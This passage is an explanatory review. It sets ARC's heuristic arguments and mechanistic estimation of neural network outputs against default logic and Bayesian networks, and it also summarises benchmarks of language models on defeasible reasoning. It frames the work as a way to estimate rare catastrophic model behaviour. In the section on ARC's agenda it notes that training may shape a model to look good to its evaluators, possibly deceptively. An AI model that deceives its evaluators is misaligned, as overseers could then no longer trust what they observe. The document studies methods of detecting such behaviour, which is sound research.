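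Communications of the ACM points out that the weights in a neural network do not correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, so the system cannot justify a conclusion with a chain of meaningful relationships in the way Pearl had intended. Pearl has dismissed current methods as "just fitting a curve to data".

Graphs are still common where people want to see and dispute the assumptions. Engineers and ecologists use Bayesian networks to assess risks for which they have few records. Epidemiologists draw causal diagrams to decide which variables to adjust for. If age affects both exercise and heart disease, a study of exercise should adjust for age. If both exercise injuries and heart disease send people to hospital, then hospital admission is a collider, and studying only hospital patients can create a spurious association that a larger data set would not remove. Message passing is also still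 used outside AI research. Microsoft used it to rate Xbox players, and 5G receivers typically use a form of it to decode data.

### Language models on default reasoning

Default reasoning can now be studied experimentally in language models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken 2025) tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 reasoning patterns, including the penguin and the Nixon diamond. The best model gave the accepted answer 96.5 percent of the time on the uncontroversial patterns. Prompting the better models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by 11 points on average. Some then treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or rejected a reasonable default because it was not a valid deduction.

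Some models are worse at withdrawing a conclusion than at drawing it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models facts one at a time about invented things, so that they could not rely on what they had read about real ones. When GPT-5.1 had accepted a default conclusion, it answered correctly after 97 percent of the updates that supported the conclusion but only 3.5 percent of those that defeated it. GPT-5-mini identified 95 percent of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion but gave the correct new answer after only 20 percent of them.

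This does not seem to be a fixed limit. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between supporting and defeating updates was 67 points without extended reasoning and less than one point with it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found the opposite when they prompted mostly older models to spell out their steps, which differs from training a model to reason at length.

Larger structures are still difficult for language models. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,440 problems in formal argumentation, with answers checked by computer. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest score, 82.4 percent, though the test did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. Its score fell from 88.1 percent on the simplest third of the problems to 76.5 percent on the most complex third. Training the small model Qwen3.5-4B on similar problems raised its score from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. Most of the gain came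 from problems that required changing a set of rules to produce a requested result, where its score rose from 24 to 80 percent. On analysing rules as given, it rose only from 16 to 27 percent.

A perfect score may also mean less than it appears to. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 of its tasks, which involve filling gaps in a theory or adding exceptions to it. But simple mechanical repairs also solved all of them. If a theory predicts that all birds fly and someone observes a penguin that does not, an exception for that one penguin passes the test, although the theory will still predict that other penguins fly.

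Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, made this shortcut less useful by asking for one exception rule that repairs several small worlds and, as in circumscription, marks as few objects abnormal as possible. The strongest models marked about 1 to 1.5 more objects per world than a solver's lower bound. In two of the three versions of the task, this excess roughly doubled on new worlds. Because the solver could choose exceptions separately in each world, the models' rules may be closer to the best possible than these figures suggest.

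### Rules and networks written by language models

Language models do much better when they write the rules and leave the search to a solver. Ren and colleagues asked 14 models from 2025 or earlier to compute answer sets unaided. On average, the models succeeded on 23.2 percent of artificial programs and 8.6 percent of classic ones such as Sudoku. Szeider had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write programs, run them in the solver clingo and correct them. It solved all 128 problems in every run. He had refined its instructions on a few of the easier problems, but not on the hard versions.

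In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave each model an empty file and up to an hour to write a complete set of rules for answering questions about images. On a benchmark of real photographs, a set of rules written by people answered 77.5 percent of the questions correctly. Three of the four frontier models wrote rules that scored between 92.8 and 98.8 percent, while GPT-5's scored 41.8 percent. The benchmark supplied descriptions of the images and translations of the questions, so the models had to write only the reasoning rules. Even so, a program can now do much of the writing and repair that Reiter and Criscuolo had left to the designer.

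Researchers are trying the same with Bayesian networks. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to propose the graph, with or without data, and *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses them to fill in the probabilities. This could relieve the shortage of numbers that McCarthy and Hayes complained about, since a language model will supply an estimate for almost anything. Diagnostic networks tolerated random errors well in tests in the 1990s, but a language model that has learned a common misconception may repeat that error throughout a network.

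### A precedent from 1990

Bayesian networks succeeded when specialists supplied most of the knowledge and data was scarce. When researchers had millions of examples and the hardware to train on them, models without explicit independence assumptions did better in perception and language. The shift to Bayesian networks around 1990 is therefore good evidence about how to use limited, explicit knowledge, but not about which methods will last once data and computing power are plentiful.

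The choice of method also depends on what the task requires. A neural network that predicts well is enough for transcribing speech, but an epidemiologist has to defend each assumption, and a scheduling program has to satisfy every constraint. Graphs and default rules survived in work with requirements like these. A new method's resemblance to Bayesian networks is therefore a reason for optimism mainly if it will face similar conditions, where people can state the structure of the problem and there is too little data to learn everything from it.

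## Heuristic arguments, 2022 to 2026

The weights of a trained neural network determine its output for every possible input. Yet nobody can work out from the weights how often a large network will make a particular mistake, so researchers run it on many inputs and count. Someone with a copy of the network has all the facts and is uncertain only about their consequences, unlike a doctor, who is uncertain because some facts about the patient are missing.

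Christiano and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe. They wanted to estimate what a computation does by reasoning about the computation itself. They expected formal proofs about modern networks to be impossible, and they modeled their approach on the informal reasoning that number theorists use when they cannot prove something.

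### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is much harder to calculate. Under the presumption of independence, if nobody knows of a connection between two quantities X and Y, we provisionally take the average of their product, E[XY], to be E[X]E[Y]. The probability is then about 1/(ln N)^2, so there should be about N/(ln N)^2 twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, and the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. Nobody had proved that there are infinitely many when the paper appeared. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the presumption of independence in essentially this form in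 2012.

Further arguments then correct the estimate. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The number 3 can never divide both x and x + 2, so the probability that it divides neither is 1/3, rather than the 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that independence would give. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and for 7 it is 35/36. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The corrections work well in practice. For x below a million, adding up 1/(ln x)^2 gives about 6,250 pairs, the corrections raise this to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

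The same presumption fails for x and x + 1. It again predicts about N/(ln N)^2 prime pairs, and infinitely many with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account only for chance in how individual numbers turn out, not for the possibility that someone will point out a connection.

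Some connections are much harder to notice. Fermat's last theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If being an nth power and being a sum of two nth powers were independent, the probability of any solution for n = 4 would be 2.8 percent, and checking small cases soon brings it close to zero. For n = 3, the same assumption gives a probability of 1, even though there are no solutions. Checking small cases doesn't clearly expose the error, because the n = 3 estimate predicts only about three solutions with a and b up to a million. If the assumption held, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding none in that range. There are no solutions for an algebraic reason. Any large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

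In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no positive integer solutions. The presumption of independence instead predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. Based on a random sample of the 105 unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for ruling out bad arguments.

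### Heuristic estimators

A formal standard for proofs is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "not a valid proof". Christiano and colleagues propose an analogous program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a formally defined quantity and any number of arguments, and always returns a best guess, even with no arguments. It has to accept several arguments because no single one settles the question.

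They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If someone can prove that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X does not change the estimate of X.
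- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates fail quickly. One such estimator accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint between the best ones. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

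The list doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because no estimator can guarantee this. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with nothing else known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead an estimator can therefore usually do so by selecting which true arguments to give it.

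### A circuit with three inputs

Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean circuits as a simple place to look for an estimator. A circuit combines bits with gates such as AND, OR and XOR (which gives 1 if its two inputs differ), and the task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random. Their example has three inputs. If every gate's inputs were independent, the output would be 1 with probability 30/64, but the right answer is 2/8. The following circuit has the same two values:

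| Gate | Inputs | Estimate, presuming independence | True probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | z1 OR z2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | z2 OR z3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| C | z1 XOR z3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | A AND C | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| E | B AND C | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Output | D XOR E | 30/64 | 2/8 |

The estimates are correct for every gate before the last. If D and E were independent, they would differ with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But both are 0 when their shared input C is 0. Accounting for this, while still treating A and B as independent, lowers the estimate to 12/64, which is too low. When C is 1, exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1, so A and B cannot both be 0. Adding this argument raises the estimate to 16/64, or 2/8.

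For a circuit with eight possible inputs, trying them all gives the exact probability that the output is 1. A large circuit may have too many possible inputs to try, and distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 by sampling would take about 2^256 random inputs. A heuristic argument can still give an estimate. If the output is 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated conditions all hold, and each holds half the time, multiplying their probabilities gives 2^−256.

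Christiano and colleagues also wanted an estimate that explains the answer. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and better evidence than most heuristic arguments provide. But the results would be the same if someone had scrambled the circuit's structure without changing its outputs, so sampling does not show what in the circuit produces the 1s.

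### From means to cumulants

Their best attempt at an estimator works on circuits whose gates add or multiply real numbers. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The simplest version, mean propagation, goes through the gates in order and estimates the mean of each. At a sum gate it adds the means of the inputs, which is exact. At a product gate it multiplies them, which assumes the inputs are independent. If an input z with mean 0 and variance 1 is multiplied by itself, the estimate is 0, although the mean of z² is 1.

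Covariance propagation also tracks how pairs of values vary together. The covariance of x and y, Cov(x, y), is E[xy] − E[x]E[y], and the variance of x is its covariance with itself. The rules are:

| To estimate | Sum gate, x + y | Product gate, xy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[x] + E[y] | E[x]E[y] + Cov(x, y) |
| Covariance with an earlier value w | Cov(x, w) + Cov(y, w) | E[x]Cov(y, w) + E[y]Cov(x, w) |
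| Variance | Var(x) + Var(y) + 2Cov(x, y) | Var(x)Var(y) + Cov(x, y)² + 2E[x]E[y]Cov(x, y) + E[x]²Var(y) + E[y]²Var(x) |

For the circuit (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), mean propagation gives 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain z2, so their covariance is 1, and covariance propagation gives the correct mean of 1.

The product rules for covariance and variance depend on how three or four values vary together, but covariance propagation tracks only pairs. The rules therefore rely on a guess that the values are jointly normal, which is the maximum-entropy choice given their means and covariances. This guess can be badly wrong. For a standard normal z, covariance propagation correctly finds that z² has mean 1 and variance 2, and that z⁴ has mean 3. But when it multiplies z² by z⁴ to get z⁶, it estimates their covariance as 4 instead of 12. It therefore estimates the mean of z⁶ as 3 + 4 = 7, while the true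 value is 15.

The missing 8 is a third-order cumulant. Cumulants extend means and covariances to larger groups of values, and each one measures what the smaller groups leave unexplained. For three values it is

κ(x, y, w) = E[xyw] − E[x]E[y]E[w] − Cov(x, y)E[w] − Cov(x, w)E[y] − Cov(y, w)E[x]

Cumulant propagation uses one rule for each type of gate. At a sum gate, κ(x + y, w, …) = κ(x, w, …) + κ(y, w, …). At a product gate, κ(xy, w, …) equals κ(x, y, w, …) plus one product for each way of dividing the other values into two groups. Each product is the cumulant of x with the first group times the cumulant of y with the second. If a rule needs a cumulant that the program has not tracked, the program uses 0. This generalizes the presumption of independence, since it assumes by default that a group of values has no interaction beyond those of its smaller subgroups.

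Tracking every cumulant soon takes too much computation. A circuit with 1,000 gates has about 500,000 pairs of gates and 166 million groups of three. An argument is a list of the groups of gates whose cumulants the program should track. For (z1 + z2)(1 + z2), a list of three pairs is enough to carry the covariance from z2 to the two factors. To combine several arguments, the program merges their lists. An argument contains no claim that could be false, since the program calculates each cumulant itself, but a badly chosen list can still produce a bad estimate.

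Cumulant propagation has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. It can give a negative estimate for the mean of a square, so Christiano and colleagues considered it inadequate.

### The no-coincidence principle

Pointing out structure helps only if the structure exists. Suppose a circuit with 100 binary inputs looks as though it should output 1 half the time, but it always outputs 1. There might be a reason, or it might be a coincidence across all 2^100 cases. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a good estimator exists for which this kind of coincidence never happens. In their formulation, no set of arguments can permanently drive the probability of a true statement to zero, because some further argument will always raise it again. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the general idea the no-coincidence principle.

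The evidence for it comes from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1, although the obvious heuristic implies that the two are equally common. Many decades later, mathematicians found a reason. The even split applies to primes and their powers together, and the square of any odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians have explained most well-studied regularities at least this well, even where they have no proof. They consider the consistency of strong axiom systems the most likely exception.

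This is suggestive, but mathematicians choose which patterns to study, and the conjecture also needs an account of what counts as an explanation. Checking all 2^100 inputs would prove that the circuit always gives 1, but it would only replace one surprising fact with 2^100 smaller ones. An explanation therefore has to be short compared with what it explains. ARC later proposed a more exact version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Roughly, if a circuit has a certain property that a random circuit would almost never have, there is a short explanation that a program can check quickly. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes studying the conjecture in wide networks with zero-mean activation functions, because the outputs of such networks are nearly independent.

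### The matching sampling principle

For several years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no clear test of whether an estimator was good. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts the test that an estimator should do at least as well as running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

The practical motive for heuristic arguments is to estimate the probability of disasters too rare to find by testing. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^−18, and random testing would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

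The matching sampling principle is a conjecture about every type of network. It says that there is an estimator for that type and, for each setting of the weights, an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter. Given the explanation and a number N, the estimator must

- take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on N random inputs;
- have a mean squared error no larger than the average of those N outputs would have;
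- be mechanistic.

As stated, this has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. In the final version, the network receives a second input, the context, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts, since a short explanation cannot list the answer for every context.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC gives the example of a network with n yes/no inputs that appears to have an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Treating these as a random sample would suggest that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator should instead answer 100/2^n, because only 100 of the 2^n cases have been tested and its estimate for the rest is still 0. It may move to 1 only when given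 a structural reason.

The case for the principle rests on the no-coincidence principle, though sampling relies on the very inference that the rule forbids. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs should have an average output of 0.5 but has 0.49. Sampling can detect this with about 10,000 runs. Under the no-coincidence principle, a discrepancy this large over 2^100 input combinations must have a cause. If gates share inputs, the explanation can include the resulting correlations, as in the three-input circuit. If only the first ten inputs affect the output, the explanation can include that fact instead, and the estimator can then run all 1,024 relevant cases. With time for only 512, it would run those and presume 0.5 for the rest, which is still slightly better than sampling.

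An explanation is useful for safety only if someone can find it. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version, in which a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in no more time than the training takes.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on random instances of several problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists intersections of random half-spaces, the number of solutions to random logical formulas, and the permanents of random matrices. The result closest to AI concerns neural networks.

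### Wide random networks

ARC first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the model's internals beat naive sampling, and the team then moved to simpler networks that it could analyse theoretically.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are random, as they would be before training, with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the width, the number of units in a layer. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The task is to estimate the network's average output over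 all inputs for one particular set of weights.

The method is a refined form of cumulant propagation and never runs the network on an input. A unit in the first hidden layer adds up n inputs, so its sum is normal with mean 0 and variance close to 2. After ReLU, its mean is about 0.56 and its variance about 0.68. For a unit in the next layer, which receives a weighted sum of such values, the program calculates the sum's mean from the actual weights. It treats the sum as roughly normal because it has many small, nearly independent parts. The simplest version tracks the mean of every unit and one average variance per layer. More accurate versions track all covariances, then third-order and fourth-order cumulants to correct the normal approximation.

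Two details were essential, because without them the error stopped falling as the networks got wider and the method could no longer compete with sampling. First, the program has to take more care with cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. Rough formulas for the covariance of two different units do little harm, since that covariance is small in a wide network, but a unit's variance does not shrink with width. Second, when the highest order that the program tracks is odd, it must also keep one summary number from the next order up.

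Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε². At some width, then, it must win. The proof covers activation functions that are polynomials, which ReLU is not, but the experiments used ReLU. They compared the errors at width 256 for equal numbers of arithmetic operations, with the true averages taken from 17 billion samples per network:

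| Hidden layers | Mean squared error of the best versions, compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | larger once the program tracks fourth-order cumulants |

A mean squared error 1,000 times smaller means a typical error about 30 times smaller. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, reduced sampling's mean squared error by a factor of 10 at most.

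The mechanistic estimate's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the output was 1 only if a value exceeded 3, and compared the method with sampling 5,695 times, which takes a similar number of operations. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, sampling is worse than guessing zero. It usually finds no cases, and if it finds one, its estimate is 100 times too high. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error below 30 percent. It kept some advantage until probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695, where it did little better than guessing zero.

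These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not time. In wall-clock time on a modern GPU, the method beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost in deeper ones. Much of the time went to a few operations the researchers had written inefficiently in Python. The program also repeated some calculations, which the operation counts leave out on the assumption that better code would avoid them. Wu and colleagues expected such code to close most of the gap but had not written it.

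Depth is a more basic limit, because the method's error grows with the number of layers while sampling's error does not. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks, or in narrow ones when the required accuracy is high.

The method assumes that low-order cumulants contain most of the information, as they do in a random network. Training breaks this assumption by making units work together, so a few particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and nothing in the algorithm identifies them. A layer of 256 units has about 175 million groups of four. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The missing inductive step would update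 the estimator's list of important cumulants after each step of training.

Researchers have also had some success using these estimates to train networks. The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a program can adjust the weights to improve them. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, though it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits with a similar method that tracked only means and covariances. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve the estimators for random MLPs.

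### The agenda in mid-2026

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is researcher Mike Winer's personal account of how these pieces should fit together. A program would monitor a model's training, detect each new piece of structure as it appears, and convert it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would then estimate the probability that the model causes a catastrophe. Developers would train the model to lower that estimate, without having to wait for a catastrophic output to turn up in testing.

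Winer is frank about how much is missing:

| What the plan needs | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of computation | Methods for random instances of several problems, including wide MLPs |
| A way to find structure during training and turn it into advice | "Half-baked" ideas, and no non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Specific technical questions, on which ARC has spent very little time |
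| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for | Very little recent work; in Winer's view, the most neglected part |
| A test of whether a model does well for the right reasons (optional) | No precise conjecture, and mostly on hold |

ARC wants to watch training because finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code in a reasonable time than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them alone would not help, but someone who had seen how they arose might still understand them. Such an understanding could be a very short description. For example, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed completely determine the weights of the game-playing network AlphaZero. But computing the weights from this description takes as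 long as training the network did. Winer suggests that advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

The rule against generalizing from samples also needs an exception for real-world inputs. Nobody can work out from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for help with homework, so someone has to collect examples. Winer defends the exception by arguing that training may have shaped the model to look good to its evaluators, perhaps deceptively, but nothing has shaped users' requests for that purpose. ARC would therefore learn about the inputs from samples but reason about the model mechanistically.

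Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and puts its chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 percent. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations for trained networks automatically and efficiently, including networks trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. It would also have to do this before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The approach also depends on a less certain claim, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that a search comparable to the training run could produce it. He thinks this is less than 50 percent likely. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to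 twelve months.

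## Whether heuristic arguments resemble default logic or Bayesian networks

The calculations in the theory of heuristic arguments look much more like those of Bayesian networks than those of default logic. But the theory makes and withdraws assumptions more like default logic does, and its standard for a valid argument was also closer to default logic's until ARC began comparing estimates with sampling.

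Christiano and colleagues did not ask whether their theory more closely resembles default logic or Bayesian networks. Their review of related work covers random models of the primes, interactive proofs, and systems that assign probabilities to sentences of logic, but neither of these traditions. In an appendix, they compare their estimators with reasoning in a causal graph, which has the same form as a Bayesian network, but only to distinguish two directions of reasoning. They also use the word "defeasible", which philosophers were already using when AI researchers rediscovered the idea around 1980, according to *Defeasible Reasoning*, an essay on the philosopher John Pollock's website.

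A commenter on the post *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* suggests, as speculation, describing circuits with log-linear models, which have the same form as Markov logic. In such a model, weights on a circuit's features determine the circuit's probability. A simple set of weights that makes a surprising property very likely would then count as a reason for the property.

| | Default logic | Bayesian networks | Heuristic arguments |
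|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Implicit: a property is irrelevant unless the facts or rules connect it with the conclusion | Explicit: the missing arrows | A default guess, until an argument points out a connection |
| Conflicting reasons | Can produce several extensions | Enter a single calculation | Have to produce a single number, but by no general rule so far |
| Standard for a right answer | Intuition about examples | The laws of probability, once someone has supplied the graph and tables | In 2022, intuition about examples; since 2025, also the average error on random instances |
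| Efficient algorithms | For restricted languages | When the clusters are small | For particular problems |
| Tests against a rival | Rare | Trials against other diagnostic methods | Comparisons with random sampling |

### Independence until further notice

In Reiter's notation, one could write the presumption of independence as

X and Y are quantities : E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] / E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

This is a normal default, and like the rule about birds it covers cases that nobody has thought about yet.

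Mike Winer's account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda includes an example that resembles Reiter's default logic, in which a bird is presumed to fly unless it is known to be an exception, such as a penguin. The example concerns a function that is +1 for whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others, and the task is to estimate its average up to 2^30, about a billion. Winer's estimator starts from the presumption that the function is +1 half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. If it computes a million values and finds a surplus of 1,000 in favour of +1, it estimates the average as 1,000 / 2^30, or about one in a million, whereas sampling would give one in a thousand. ARC accepts that the values may be related, but holds that if they are, some argument would show this and correct the estimator.

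Heuristic arguments resemble default logic less in how they handle objections. A default rule is blocked only by beliefs that contradict it, and the program may then reach no conclusion. A heuristic estimator can change its estimate in response to an argument well short of a proof, and it must still return a number. To get that number, Christiano and colleagues use a second heuristic of Terence Tao's, which treats two events as conditionally independent given whatever connects them if that connection is obvious and no one suspects another.

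*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* includes a small example. A random whole number is divisible by 4 with probability 1/4 and by 6 with probability 1/6, so if these were independent, it would be divisible by both with probability 1/24. But every multiple of 4 or 6 is even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. Assuming independence only among even numbers gives a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct. This calculation uses a Bayesian network with arrows from "even" to the other two properties.

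One can think of a heuristic argument as starting from a graph with no arrows and adding them as a person or program finds connections. The designer of a Bayesian network draws the whole graph beforehand, and the inference algorithm uses it without changing it. By leaving out an arrow, the designer claims that one variable does not directly depend on another, whereas the presumption of independence in a heuristic argument is a guess used until someone finds a connection.

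Such a guess can greatly reduce the computation needed. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 billiard balls on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and ask how likely it is that most of them will be on the left after 20 seconds. The state of the table consists of 60 numbers, because each ball has a position and a velocity in two dimensions. If we assume the balls are independent, a program needs to track only the distribution of one ball's four numbers, and the answer comes out extremely close to 50 percent.

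But the estimate ignores the case where all the balls start out moving almost exactly parallel to the dividing line, in separate lanes, so that they never collide and never leave the left half. It misses this case because it gives every pair of balls a fresh chance of colliding at each moment. The chance that a ball moves straight enough to stay in its lane for t seconds falls roughly as 1/t, so the chance that all 15 do falls roughly as 1/t^15. The bias that the estimate predicts falls exponentially, which is eventually much faster, so after a long enough time most of the remaining bias to the left comes from the missing case. Nobody had to assert that this case was impossible, and nothing in the calculation draws attention to it.

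### Intuition as the standard

Logicists tested their systems on examples such as Tweety, Nixon and the Yale shooting, where people already agreed on the answer or at least had strong views. The standard for heuristic estimators in 2022 was similar. *Research update*, a post about ARC's follow-up work, describes the 2022 paper's aim as an efficient estimator that formalizes "intuitively valid" reasoning.

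Christiano and colleagues made this into a test for estimators. Each test case consists of a quantity (such as the number of twin primes below 2^256), an informal argument that most people find convincing, and the estimate that the argument supports. An estimator passes if some formal version of the argument brings its answer close to that estimate, and the answer stays close whatever further arguments the estimator is given, including misleading ones.

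They had no definition of a spurious argument, so they chose cases in which a large revision to an estimate would astonish experts. The cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits. If those bits behave like independent coin tosses, a random input gives all zeros with probability 2^−256. Arguments that change this estimate by about 2^−256 are easy to find, but one that changed it by 2^−128 would be a major discovery in cryptanalysis. An estimator that accepts such an argument is probably faulty.

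An estimator could pass any fixed list of cases by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore planned to keep a large private set of cases, as machine learning researchers do. That set would have been a stricter test than default logic usually faced, because logicians published their examples and could adjust their systems to fit them. The test would still have relied on people to judge which arguments are good.

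Too much freedom in choosing arguments also causes problems. Harald Cramér's model of the primes treats each whole number x above 1 as prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The model ignores that nearly all primes are odd. One might correct this by letting an argument prove a property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that this would allow arguments for any conclusion. The program would need a way to decide which properties are fair to use, which mathematicians using Cramér's model decide by judgment.

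Probability theory gives a Bayesian network a firmer standard. People can dispute the graph, but given the graph and the tables, every question has exactly one right answer. The quantities in the 2022 paper also have true values, but these do not settle whether an argument is valid, because a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth. The matching sampling principle avoids this problem by scoring the estimator's average error instead of its individual arguments. ARC's estimator has passed a test of this kind on random perceptrons, and the test did not require a definition of a valid argument.

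### Selected arguments

An estimator's answer depends on which arguments it receives, so whoever chooses them can influence it. Christiano and colleagues show how bad this can get, using the infinite sum

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1, with no pattern that anyone can find. An argument consists of computing one value of f. The estimator counts the terms it has seen and takes the others to be 0 on average. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the total has a variance of about 3.6, so it is typically about 2 in size.

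Someone who presents only positive terms can nevertheless push the estimate as high as they like. About 150,000 of them are enough to reach 100. An opponent can then bring the estimate down to −100 with about 1.2 million negative terms, and the first person can raise it again. If they keep alternating like this, the estimate never settles, even though every argument is correct.

Letting two sides take turns does not fix this. Suppose instead that f(x) is 2 a third of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so that it still averages zero. On each turn, a side presents its largest remaining term. The kth positive term is near x = 3k and the kth negative term near x = 1.5k, so their sizes are about 2/(3k)^(2/3) and 1.59/(3k)^(2/3). The positive term is larger in every round, and the differences add up to infinity even though X is finite.

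Even when X is known to lie within a fixed range, the estimate can swing between the two ends of that range forever. Suppose X is the same kind of sum of +1s and −1s, but cut off at −1 and 1. If the terms presented so far add up to −100, the estimator will treat X as almost certainly −1. If later terms bring the total to 100, it will treat X as almost certainly 1.

In this respect, the estimator resembles a credulous default reasoner more than a Bayesian network. With the Quaker and Republican rules, such a reasoner's conclusion can depend on which rule it applies first. The cause is different, because a default reasoner starts with all the rules and must apply every one it can, while the estimator has only what somebody has chosen to give it. But in both cases the formal system accepts incompatible conclusions as reasonable, and something outside the system determines the choice between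 them.

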